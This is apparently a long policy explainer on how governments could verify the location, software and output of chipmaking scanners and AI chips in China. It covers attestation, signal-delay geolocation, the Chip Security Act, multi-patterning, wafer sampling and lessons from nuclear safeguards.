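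Mobile phones identify themselves in a simple way, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Every phone has a unique number that it transmits when joining a network, and the network refuses the phone if the number is on a list of stolen handsets. This is weak proof because a thief may be able to change the number. Attestation instead relies on a secret key that never leaves the device.

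### A signed report, step by step

During manufacture, the maker would put a security chip into the scanner's control computer, and the chip would generate a pair of keys. The private key would stay inside the chip and produce signatures. The maker would file the public key with the scanner's serial number. Anyone with the public key could check a signature but not produce one.

The scanner also has to record what software it is running. When the control computer starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite reads the next program before launching it and computes its hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each program does the same for the one after it. If the computer kept these hashes in an ordinary list, later software could edit the list. The security chip therefore keeps one running value and updates it with every hash:

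new value = hash(old value followed by the next program's hash)

Only a restart can reset this value. If the third program to load has been doctored, the value changes before that program starts, and the program can't undo the change.

An owner could still record an accurate report and replay it later, so the checker first sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The security chip signs the challenge together with the running value and any other data the scanner reports. The checker verifies the signature with the public key, confirms that the reply contains the new challenge, and compares the running value with the values that approved software should produce.

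The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, named the parties to this procedure in RFC 9334 (2023):

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who might do it for a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The scanner |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's key | ASML or Nikon |
| Reference value provider | Lists what approved software and parts look like | ASML or Nikon |
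| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The maker, or a body that governments choose |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The Dutch or Japanese licensing authority, or BIS |

One organization can hold several of these roles. If ASML were also the verifier, a government would receive only ASML's conclusion. If the government ran the verifier itself, it would need ASML's public keys and reference values, but it would see the evidence directly.

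Attestation can show that a scanner is running approved software, but not that the software is receiving correct information. If somebody tampers with a sensor, the security chip will still sign the false reading.

### What a scanner could report

The maker would decide what the security chip signs. Much of the useful information is of a kind that service engineers already look at:

| Signed information | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
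|---|---|---|
| Identity of the light source, lens, wafer stage and other main modules | A module that the owner has sold or swapped | Changes inside a module that keeps its key |
| Software version | Altered or unapproved software | Separate equipment that the fab has added around the scanner |
| Enabled options | An upgrade that arrived as a file | Improvements made outside the maker's software |
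| Number of exposures | Whether the scanner is running, and how hard | Whose wafers it is printing |
| Time since the maker's last service | A scanner that somebody else maintains | Who that is |

Each module needs its own key. Otherwise the control computer can only read a serial number from the module's memory, and someone who can copy a serial plate can probably copy that too. Infineon, a German chipmaker, already puts a key into its security chips at the factory so that customers can later confirm the chips' origin, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In 2020 Infineon also studied adding location tracking to its microcontrollers and found that programming them in secure rooms would turn a $2 part into a $5 one. It dropped the idea, but the extra cost would be trivial on a scanner.

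The exposure count would be the easiest entry to check against the owner's claims. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour without a break makes about 600,000 wafer exposures in three months. If the owner has declared it idle and the signed count has risen by half a million, somebody has been using it. The counter would have to be one that can only go up, so that the owner couldn't wind it back. If a fab regards its output as a trade secret, the scanner could sign a range instead of an exact figure. Working out which chips the scanner prints would take much more detailed data than a total.

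None of these entries records who owns the scanner, so it would send the same report if a company on the Entity List bought the fab.

### Satellites, radio masts and signal delay

The report must also include the machine's location. A satellite receiver can usually place a device within 3 to 100 meters, but it needs a clear view of the sky, and a scanner sits in a cleanroom inside a large building. The owner could run a cable from an antenna on the roof, but could then send false signals through it. IAPS estimates that faking GPS signals takes about $200 of equipment.

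A device can also estimate its location from the signals of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in most cities. An owner can imitate these signals too, and someone has to keep the map of transmitters current. Mike Borza, a security specialist at the chip design company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that the map of Wi-Fi hotspots Google made several years ago is quite obsolete.

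IAPS thinks such methods are probably secure enough for owners who are very worried about being caught, such as an international company under close supervision. A Korean-owned fab in China that depends on American licenses fits that description much better than a Chinese chipmaker that secretly supplies Huawei. DMG MORI gets around the weakness of GPS with a second reading from a colleague, who has to travel to the site.

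IAPS prefers to measure how long a device takes to answer a signal. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go there and back, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the scanner can be at most 10 × 200 / 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. It is almost always closer, because cables do not run straight and computers take time to respond. Signals through the air travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a verifier who suspected a private radio link would have to allow for almost 1,500 kilometers.

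The signature prevents a nearer computer from answering for the scanner. An owner can make the scanner seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light.

The weakness is that honest reply times vary. If they range from 5 to 15 milliseconds, the verifier has to accept any reply that takes up to 15, or it will accuse honest owners. An owner who leased a fast private line could then match the quickest honest reply and have 10 milliseconds to spare. At about 100 kilometers per millisecond, that would hide a move of 1,000 kilometers.

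*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this slack for AI chips by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that replies bypass the owner's computers and network. In simulation, a low-delay 5G setting cut the spread in honest reply times to 2.6 milliseconds. With that setting, the verifier rejected every reply that had traveled through 300 kilometers of extra fiber. On ordinary 5G, it took 2,000 kilometers of extra fiber for the verifier to reject every reply. The simulated cell served a single device and carried no other traffic, so a real installation would probably do worse.

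### A move across the street

Even a spread of 2.6 milliseconds is far too wide for the moves that matter most inside China. If the landmark stood beside a scanner's declared fab in Shanghai, a move would lengthen the round trip by at least these amounts:

| New location | Distance | Extra round-trip time in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| A fab across the street | 100 meters | 0.001 milliseconds |
| A fab elsewhere in the city | 20 kilometers | 0.2 milliseconds |
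| Wuxi | About 120 kilometers | 1.2 milliseconds |
| Beijing | About 1,070 kilometers | 10.7 milliseconds |

With a spread of 2.6 milliseconds, only the move to Beijing would stand out. The move across the street would be 2,600 times too small to detect.

This matters less for AI chips. American rules mainly aim to keep the most advanced ones out of China, so a check that can tell Malaysia from China is mostly enough. The same check would work for EUV scanners, which nobody may export to China. If one disappeared from a fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and started up in Shanghai, about 700 kilometers away, its replies to a Taiwanese landmark would take at least 7 milliseconds longer. But the immersion scanners in China are there legally, and the restrictions depend on which fab has them.

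Other measurements could detect a local move. Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a method in which neighboring systems keep checking that the others are still nearby. The method does not show where the systems are, but anyone who wanted to move one undetected would have to move them all. A scanner could exchange such signals with the inspection and coating machines around it, but the machines come from several makers, which would have to agree on a common system.

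A beacon fixed to the cleanroom floor could also verify the scanner's location. Radio signals travel 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, and dedicated circuits can time them precisely enough to tell one room from another. Inspectors would need a seal on the beacon so that the owner could not move it along with the scanner.

The cheapest way to detect a local move may be to watch for gaps in a machine's reports. A scanner that normally reports every day would stop reporting while workers dismantled it, trucked it to another building and realigned its optics, which probably takes weeks. Repairs and power cuts cause gaps too, so a long gap would be a reason to call or visit the fab, which might have a good explanation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for chips, with signal delay used first and video or site inspections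 used when something looks wrong.

No method of this kind would reveal a fab that keeps its scanner in place and prints wafers for the advanced fab next door.

### How far the proposals for AI chips have got

AI chips are well ahead of scanners because they already contain the necessary keys. A rudimentary version of delay-based location works on Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Developing the software for wider use would cost under $1 million, and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier estimated that a simple software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million, including several years of upkeep.

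In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that because customers choose whether to install it, they can also disable or remove it. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on how long chips take to reply to its servers, and that this will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

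The industry has been less positive in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia's own location software relies on the same principle.

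The Chip Security Act would turn the idea into law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on March 26, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the government would spend $12 million on it through 2031. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered the text as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips for data centers. Besides signal delay, Commerce could accept regular on-site audits or statements from an American company that controls, runs and repairs the chips. The text does not direct Commerce to require a remote shutdown or physical changes to the hardware.

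The amendment also lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user. No government is known to have such a record for scanners, and the act does not cover chipmaking machines.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that by July the Senate's managers planned to add the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a bill on AI chip sales to their own defense bill. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga had said the Chip Security Act benefited from the administration's technical help, but in August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three bills.

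Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package, and they expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

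### Few ideas for chipmaking machines

In March 2024, the chip historian Chris Miller predicted that GPS-like tracking would become mandatory for chipmaking tools, Export Compliance Daily reported. He said that many companies already had some capability of this kind, and that tracking would let governments see whether equipment was "being moved towards the Russian border or moved inside of China to different facilities". Ordinary GPS could show both kinds of movement if the owner did not interfere with it, but an owner moving a machine secretly would have a strong reason to interfere.

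Later that month reporters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the idea. Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, replied, "There's no technological silver bullet out there," and said somebody would have to show that tracking was workable before BIS tried to require it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. He had spent a lot of time at the Pentagon trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers, and had found it harder than people think. Matthew Axelrod, the agency's head of enforcement, called the suggestions interesting.

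No detailed public design seems to exist yet for a chipmaking machine that can prove its own location and condition. IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald, and Rajaraman and colleagues all studied AI chips instead. The nearest existing practice is probably ASML's continuous connection to its EUV scanners, but that system is internal to the company, so a government cannot use it to check the reports independently.

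### Fitting the method to a fab

Some methods proposed for chips would not work for chipmaking machines. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, but owners could not ship a scanner this way.

Attestation and signal delay could in principle transfer to chipmaking machines, but fabs usually keep them on closed networks to protect customers' designs and avoid interruptions. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip security company, told Semiconductor Engineering that somebody who puts a chip in a private data center can set up fake versions of the servers it uses to work out its position. Signing the servers' messages solves that problem, but signed messages can't reach a machine in a fab that allows no outside connection. If a fab did allow one, its firewalls would add delays that vary with traffic, further loosening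 the limit on how far away the machine could be.

A fab employee could carry the challenge to the scanner on a memory stick and bring the signed reply out. The reply would still prove which modules and software the scanner had, but not where it was, because an employee with a few hours could forward the challenge to a scanner anywhere in the world.

Government inspectors and maintenance engineers could deliver the challenge themselves, which may be the most practical use of attestation in a fab. A 2026 American indictment shows why checking serial numbers is not enough. Prosecutors accused three men connected with Super Micro, an American server company, of smuggling servers with AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading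 serial numbers as a first screen and then asking a powered-on chip for a signed reply. The same test would expose a scanner with a copied serial-number plate.

The scanners already in China would need new hardware to prove their location and condition, and their owners would have to accept it. AI chips leave the factory with a cryptographic key inside, but many of these scanners are from a series that is years old and may not have a usable one. A software update could add a key to the control computer's ordinary storage, but a determined owner could copy it from there.

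Physical control is a harder problem. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the owner of an AI chip controls its software, network and power supply, so they put the radio, key and processor in a single package that the owner cannot open without breaking it. If these parts were separate, the owner could leave the one that answers location checks in an approved place and use the processor elsewhere. A scanner cannot be sealed this way because it fills a room and its panels have to open for maintenance. If its key were in a separate box, an owner could leave the box at the declared fab and move everything else. The key would have to be inside a part the scanner needs to expose wafers, and the scanner would have to check regularly that this part was still connected.

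Scanner repairs would add false alarms. If a scanner had ten modules with keys, and engineers replaced each one every five years, it would have two legitimate changes a year, and the Chinese fleet would have about 700. ASML would have to record each change before the scanner's next report, or the verifier would see an unknown module. Repairs by local contractors would never match ASML's records.

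Some honest replies would also arrive late, because Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that one in 1,000 misses it. Hourly checks on 350 scanners would therefore produce more than eight late honest replies a day. The verifier flags a device only when nine of its last 1,000 replies were late. If late replies are independent of one another, an honest device would trigger the flag in about one in a million such periods. With hourly checks, 1,000 replies take about six weeks. Waiting that long would be acceptable for a scanner, because its owner could hardly install it elsewhere much faster.

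### The fear of a hidden switch

A Chinese fab has to consider whether a device that sends data to a foreign company could also accept commands from it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable scanners in Taiwan, which makes the worry hard to dismiss.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in Semiconductor Engineering that checking a chip's location adds little risk for its owner. Geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area, is riskier, he said, because it gives somebody the power to shut the chip down and might let outsiders use that power too. Rajaraman and colleagues deliberately chose the riskier option. Their chip can compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which the verifier renews after each successful check, so cutting the radio link stops the chip. On a scanner, the same design would halt a production line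 whenever the network failed.

A scanner that only reported its location and condition would be easier to sell. The fab could inspect the challenge, a short random number, before passing it on. The reply could be readable text with a signature at the end, so the fab could see what it was disclosing. The fab would still have to trust that ASML's software contains no other way to access the scanner, but it already trusts that software to run the scanner.

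IAPS describes location checks as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips without letting anyone monitor the chips unilaterally. The same approach could appeal to some fabs. A company that makes only 28-nanometer chips currently has few ways to show that its scanners are all in place and have no unauthorized upgrades, and it suffers when Washington tightens the rules for everyone. It would have a reason to send reports voluntarily if they protected its supply of parts and service.

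### What the makers would gain

As with locks, the Dutch and Japanese governments would need to require the system from ASML and Nikon at about the same time, so that neither lost sales to the other. The makers' main potential gain is permission to sell. Burga argues that reliable location checks let a government approve more exports to countries it only partly trusts, and the Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to consider looser controls for chips with a security mechanism. ASML faces a proposed American ban on all immersion sales to China, and offering scanners that report their location and condition could help it argue for a narrower rule. Supporters of the ban would answer that the reports cannot show who controls the fab or which chips it makes.

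If the reports went only to ASML, however, the company would have reason to look at them as little as possible, because American rules discourage makers from confirming a diversion. A government that received the signed reports directly would not depend on the maker to report problems.

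## Can inspectors tell what chips a machine is making?

Accurate reports of a scanner's location, software and exposure count may not show whether it has been printing car chips or AI chips, because the same immersion scanner can print both. ASML built one of its best-selling series, which includes the NXT:1980Di, with 7-nanometer chips in mind. Its engineers raised that model's speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour because chipmakers needed more exposures for each chip, as de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) explained in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*. Most of the immersion scanners in China belong to this series.

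### How an older scanner prints finer chips

Pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines, is a more useful number than the "7" in 7-nanometer, which no longer measures anything on the chip. The tightest wires on TSMC's 16-nanometer chips have a pitch of 64 nanometers, compared with 40 on its 7-nanometer chips and 28 on its 5-nanometer chips, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, a 2023 article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

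Optics limit the pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens collects, and k1 depends on the fab's process but cannot fall below 0.25. For an immersion scanner, the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers, which is a pitch of 72 nanometers. Fabs usually stay at around 80. The wires on a 28-nanometer chip are farther apart than that, so one exposure per layer is usually enough. The tightest layers of a 7-nanometer chip have pitches well below the limit.

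One way around it is to split the lines between two masks, the plates that carry the pattern. The scanner prints every other line, an etch machine carves them, and the scanner then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The two sets must align to within a few nanometers. In 2016, TSMC could print a 46-nanometer pitch with one EUV exposure, while an immersion scanner needed four masks, according to Shilov (2016), *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*.

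In self-aligned patterning, machines other than the scanner do most of the work. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and a deposition machine coats them with a thin film. An etch machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line. The fab then strips away the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line was, at half the original pitch. Doing this twice quarters the pitch. The fab then needs more exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit has gaps. A forum post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, suggests that SMIC could make its tightest layers with four exposures, one for the lines and three for the cuts.

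A single exposure can mislead an inspector, as SMIC's newest process, N+3, shows. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports what SemiAnalysis' laboratory found when it took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC makes for Huawei. It concludes that SMIC prints the chip's fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry current in modern transistors, at a pitch of 128 nanometers and then quarters that pitch to 32. An inspector who saw only the 128-nanometer exposure would have no reason to suspect an advanced chip.

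The extra steps make production slower and more expensive. In 2016, an analyst at the research firm Gartner told Semiconductor Engineering that a 7-nanometer chip made without EUV can take more than 80 passes through a scanner, compared with 50 for a 28-nanometer chip (*7nm Fab Challenges*). American officials misunderstood the technique when they wrote their 2019 scanner controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce*.

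### What one undeclared scanner is worth

A scanner could make 2.4 million exposures a year only if it never stopped, but scanners stop for maintenance and to wait for wafers. If it runs 60 percent of the time, it makes 1.45 million. If a 7-nanometer wafer needs 36 immersion exposures (a dozen critical layers at an average of three each), the scanner can handle about 40,000 wafers a year, or 3,300 a month.

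Nobody has published measurements behind either the 36 exposures or the 60 percent, so it is worth seeing how much the answer moves:

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers a year at 40% use | At 60% use | At 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 36 | 27,000 | 40,000 | 54,000 |
| 48 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 80 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |

The bottom row assumes that the fab uses its immersion scanners for every pass, which would be wasteful because cheaper scanners can print the coarse layers. A rough check is SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate that SMIC's hundred-odd DUV scanners could support well over 100,000 7-nanometer wafers a month, or about 1,000 per scanner. That is less than a third of 3,300, but DUV scanners include the older, dry kind. An estimate of 40,000 wafers a year is therefore probably right to within a factor of three.

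Assuming an AI chip measures 600 square millimeters, about 90 would fit on a wafer. If half of the chips worked, 40,000 wafers would yield 1.8 million. If one in five worked, which is the low end of the estimates for SMIC's 5-nanometer process, they would yield 720,000. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips that go into its AI processors. A single scanner could therefore, in theory, do between about half and all of the critical immersion work for that target.

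A scanner cannot make chips on its own. Gartner estimated in 2016 that a fab needs $160 million of equipment for every 1,000 7-nanometer wafers it makes a month, so a line that keeps one scanner busy would cost more than $500 million. A diverted scanner would therefore help a chipmaker that already has a 7-nanometer line much more than one starting from nothing.

A year of one scanner's work might seem a natural counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity, and it is a meaningful amount. Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker in the Hua Hong group, aims to produce several thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to All About Industries' *USA Stops Delivery of Chip Manufacturing Equipment to Hua Hong*. One scanner could handle much of that volume.

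But 8 kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb no matter what else a country owns, while the value of an extra scanner depends on how many advanced chips China already makes. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's 7-nanometer capacity at close to 20,000 wafers a month, and one more scanner would have increased that by a sixth. Tom's Hardware reports that China aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometers within two years. One more scanner would increase that by about 3 percent.

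A limit counted in machines would also miss the easiest way to cheat, which is to spread the work across many of them. If each of China's roughly 350 immersion scanners spent one day a year on undeclared 7-nanometer work, the total would be nearly one scanner-year, and every machine would still be at its declared address. It would be better to count wafers and set the threshold at, say, 40,000 advanced wafers a year for the whole country.

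The time a fab takes to finish a wafer could serve the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion time. The average wafer in a large fab spends about four months in production, according to SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association. Inspectors who discovered a change of use within four months could still find most of the wafers in the building.

### Signs inside the fab

An inspector with full access could look at several kinds of evidence, none of which is conclusive except the wafers themselves:

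| Evidence | What it can distinguish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure recipes: the mask, light dose, focus and lens settings for each pass | Layers that need several closely matched passes | The fab writes the recipes, and a pattern meant for later splitting can look like an old chip's |
| Alignment data | How many times a wafer came back, and how closely the passes matched | A wafer's passes may be spread over several scanners, which align old chips carefully too |
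| Masks | The pattern itself, and the number of masks in a set | Staff can carry masks out of the room |
| Wafer routing records | Repeated deposition and etching after a single exposure | The fab keeps the records and can alter them |
| Etch and deposition tools | Whether the fab could split patterns at all | Makers of memory chips use the same techniques |
| Sample wafers | Fins and fine pitches, by direct measurement | Inspectors can test only the wafers they can reach |

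The number of masks in a set can help inspectors tell what kind of chip a fab is making. According to a survey quoted by Semiconductor Engineering in 2016, a set for a 16-nanometer chip had about 60 masks, and sets for chips below 11 nanometers were expected to have 77. A fab that claimed to make only 28-nanometer chips would have trouble explaining a set of 77, though it could more easily explain any single mask.

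Inspectors could also compare the number of exposures with the number of wafers made, much as the IAEA balances plutonium. Suppose a fab has ten scanners, says it makes only 28-nanometer chips, and needs ten immersion exposures for each wafer (an illustrative figure). At 60 percent use, its scanners would make 14.5 million exposures a year, enough for 1.45 million wafers. If the fab gave one scanner's time to 7-nanometer wafers, it would make 1.34 million wafers in total, about 7 percent fewer. Test wafers and repeated exposures could also explain a gap of that size, so the gap would give inspectors a reason to ask questions but would not prove that the fab had made 7-nanometer chips.

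Inspectors would also need an independent count of wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring a fab's purchases for undeclared materials and its exits for undeclared shipments of chips. Monitoring the passages between buildings could also reveal whether an older fab is printing layers for an advanced fab next door.

Sampling wafers would give the clearest answer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors examine partly finished chips, but its aim is to confirm that AI chips contain agreed control mechanisms. For export controls, the simplest feature to check for is fins. Foundries make 28-nanometer chips with flat transistors and use transistors with fins at 16 and 14 nanometers, where the American definition of an advanced logic chip also begins. Fins are among the first structures a fab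 builds, so most half-finished advanced wafers would already have them.

Inspectors would not need many samples. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month has about 200,000 in production if each takes four months. These wafers would travel in about 8,000 sealed pods of 25. If the fab were making one scanner's worth of advanced chips, about 13,000 of the wafers would be advanced. Inspectors who took one wafer from each of 45 randomly chosen pods would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one advanced wafer.

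A fab could not defeat this check by printing only 28-nanometer wafers on the day of a visit, because its half-finished advanced wafers would still be in the building. It would also have to move out hundreds of pods, though each is small enough to carry. So the check would work only if inspectors arrived with little notice and could choose from every pod, including those in storage.

### Signs from outside

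Satellite images and electricity use are much better at showing whether a fab is running than what it is making. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both as ways to verify that a fab has shut down. A fab that switches from 28 to 7 nanometers keeps the same roof, pumps and air handling. Each wafer needs more processing, but the fab finishes fewer of them, so its total power use might barely change.

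Inspectors can learn more from a fab's purchases. According to SemiAnalysis, a handful of Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and they often adjust the chemistry to a customer's process and feature sizes. A supplier could therefore notice when a 28-nanometer fab began ordering resist for finer work, though stockpiles and Chinese-made resist would weaken this signal. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that Western governments did not know which generation of chip the scanners already in China were making.

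Equipment orders show the scale of a chipmaker's investment. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer, but much of that equipment suits both older and advanced chips. Patent applications can show what a company is working on, but not that it has produced anything. For example, *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, reports that SMIC has filed applications describing quadruple patterning at a 24-nanometer pitch.

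*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests enlisting the American and German companies that sell chip-design software. That would not cover the most important customer, Huawei, because it designed its recent phone chips without their tools.

The strongest public evidence has come from laboratories that buy chips and take them apart. They grind or slice the chip, photograph its layers with electron microscopes and measure the pitches. SMIC announced a 7-nanometer process in early 2020 and scheduled trial production for the end of that year. In TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, an analyst admitted having doubted that the process was commercially feasible. Those doubts ended in mid-2022, about a year and a half after the planned start, when TechInsights, which specializes in such teardowns, found 7-nanometer features in a Bitcoin-mining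 chip.

The next discoveries came faster because SMIC's chips were by then going into popular phones. On December 11, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the Kirin 9030 in Huawei's new Mate 80 phone was made with the N+3 process. SemiAnalysis' laboratory found a memory part in the same model with a date code from early November, so the phone had probably been on sale for only weeks. If the wafers took the usual four months to make, SMIC had been running the process since at least that summer. TechInsights published a fuller study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), in March.

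Teardowns are less useful for finding out which machines made a chip. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt wrote for TechInsights that there is no way to identify the specific tools. The STEEL Team and colleagues could tell double from quadruple patterning, but not which wavelength of light had printed a layer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the whole mask set, including the lithography used at each layer, but this must be partly inferred from the structures.

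It is also becoming harder to tell which fab made a chip. The STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. If two companies run the same process, their chips may look alike under a microscope. Laboratories can also examine only the chips they can buy, so chips made for the military or a closed government data center might never reach them.

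Hua Hong's own 7-nanometer work became public through a news report, without a chip to examine. On March 16, 2026, Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer process (republished in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). The work began in 2025 and centers on Fab 6, which makes 28- and 22-nanometer chips, according to All About Industries. By late April, the Commerce Department had written to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA telling them to stop shipments to two Hua Hong plants, TrendForce (2026) reported, citing Reuters.

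In this case, people with inside knowledge exposed an older fab's conversion months before it was due to reach volume production. A teardown could have confirmed it only after Huali's first chips went on sale. But the public cannot check the sources' account, and American officials said only that the plants may be involved in making China's most advanced chips.

### Keeping the fab's secrets

The most useful evidence in a fab is also what the fab guards most closely. Recipes and routing records show how the fab gets working chips out of a difficult process, knowledge that takes years to acquire. Masks carry customers' designs, some for products not yet announced. A Chinese fab would also expect a foreign government to use the data to decide which parts and materials to restrict next.

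Line pitches are less sensitive than the settings used to produce them, because anyone who buys the finished chip can have a laboratory measure its pitches, while the settings stay in the fab. If inspectors measured only pitches on sample wafers, a competitor who saw the results would learn little that it could not learn by buying the chips, except about chips that are not for sale.

The rules for inspectors' short-notice visits to centrifuge halls addressed a similar problem. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that six holders of the technology and the inspectors of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, worked out the rules over two and a half years from November 1980. They wanted the same rules for every technology holder so that no company would have to reveal more than its rivals, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA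 (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*.

This kind of managed access would protect a fab's secrets but would be a weaker check on how the equipment is used. Inspectors in a centrifuge hall can look for altered pipework without seeing the machines' design. But changing from 28- to 7-nanometer chips requires new recipes and masks, which a fab would want to hide from inspectors.

A measuring device that gives only a yes-or-no answer could do better. At an enrichment plant, for example, an inspector needs to know only whether the uranium's enrichment is above the limit. Urenco, a European enrichment company, tested a monitor that measures the enrichment of the gas in a plant's product pipe. From July 1992 the monitor covered eight cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, at Capenhurst in England, and it could confirm that they were making low-enriched uranium, according to Friend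 and Ide's *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*.

A similar device for fabs could test a sample wafer and show a red light if it found a row of lines with a pitch below 60 nanometers. The fins on Intel's 14-nanometer chips have a pitch of 42 nanometers, and those on SMIC's N+3 about 32, while a 28-nanometer logic chip has no lines that close together. Fabs already measure repeating patterns by how the patterns scatter light, so the optics exist. The device would have to store no images and show no result except the red light. It would also flag many memory chips, so a memory fab would need a different test.

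Both sides would have to trust the device. The fab would worry that it secretly kept pictures, and the inspectors would worry that the fab had rigged it to show green. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same problem of hidden back doors for devices that report the location of AI chips. The two sides could build several identical units, pick one at random for the visit and take another apart. They could then test the chosen unit on wafers whose pitch both already know.

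The nuclear record suggests that this would take a long time. Decades after the centrifuge agreement, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues found in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that the IAEA still needed better methods to detect undeclared production at such plants. In January 2026 American researchers were preparing to send a new prototype enrichment sensor for IAEA testing, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026).

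An independent auditor could instead read everything and report only whether the fab had complied. Carmakers already expect their chip suppliers to pass quality audits by outside firms, so fabs are used to letting in outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. But a fab gains customers by passing a quality audit, whereas it could lose its supplies if it failed an export-control audit. If the fab paid the auditor, it would look for a lenient one, and if a foreign government paid, the fab would suspect spying.

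China's treatment of TechInsights shows how vulnerable an outside examiner can be. In October 2025 the Chinese government put the company on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*. TechInsights still published its findings on the Kirin 9030 two months later because it needed only a phone, whereas an auditor would need access to the fab.

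## Would the countries involved accept such checks?

The most revealing checks, such as sampling half-finished wafers, depend on China letting inspectors in at short notice. Many members of the US Congress do not expect China to agree to that, so they want suppliers to stop selling the machines.

### The case for a ban

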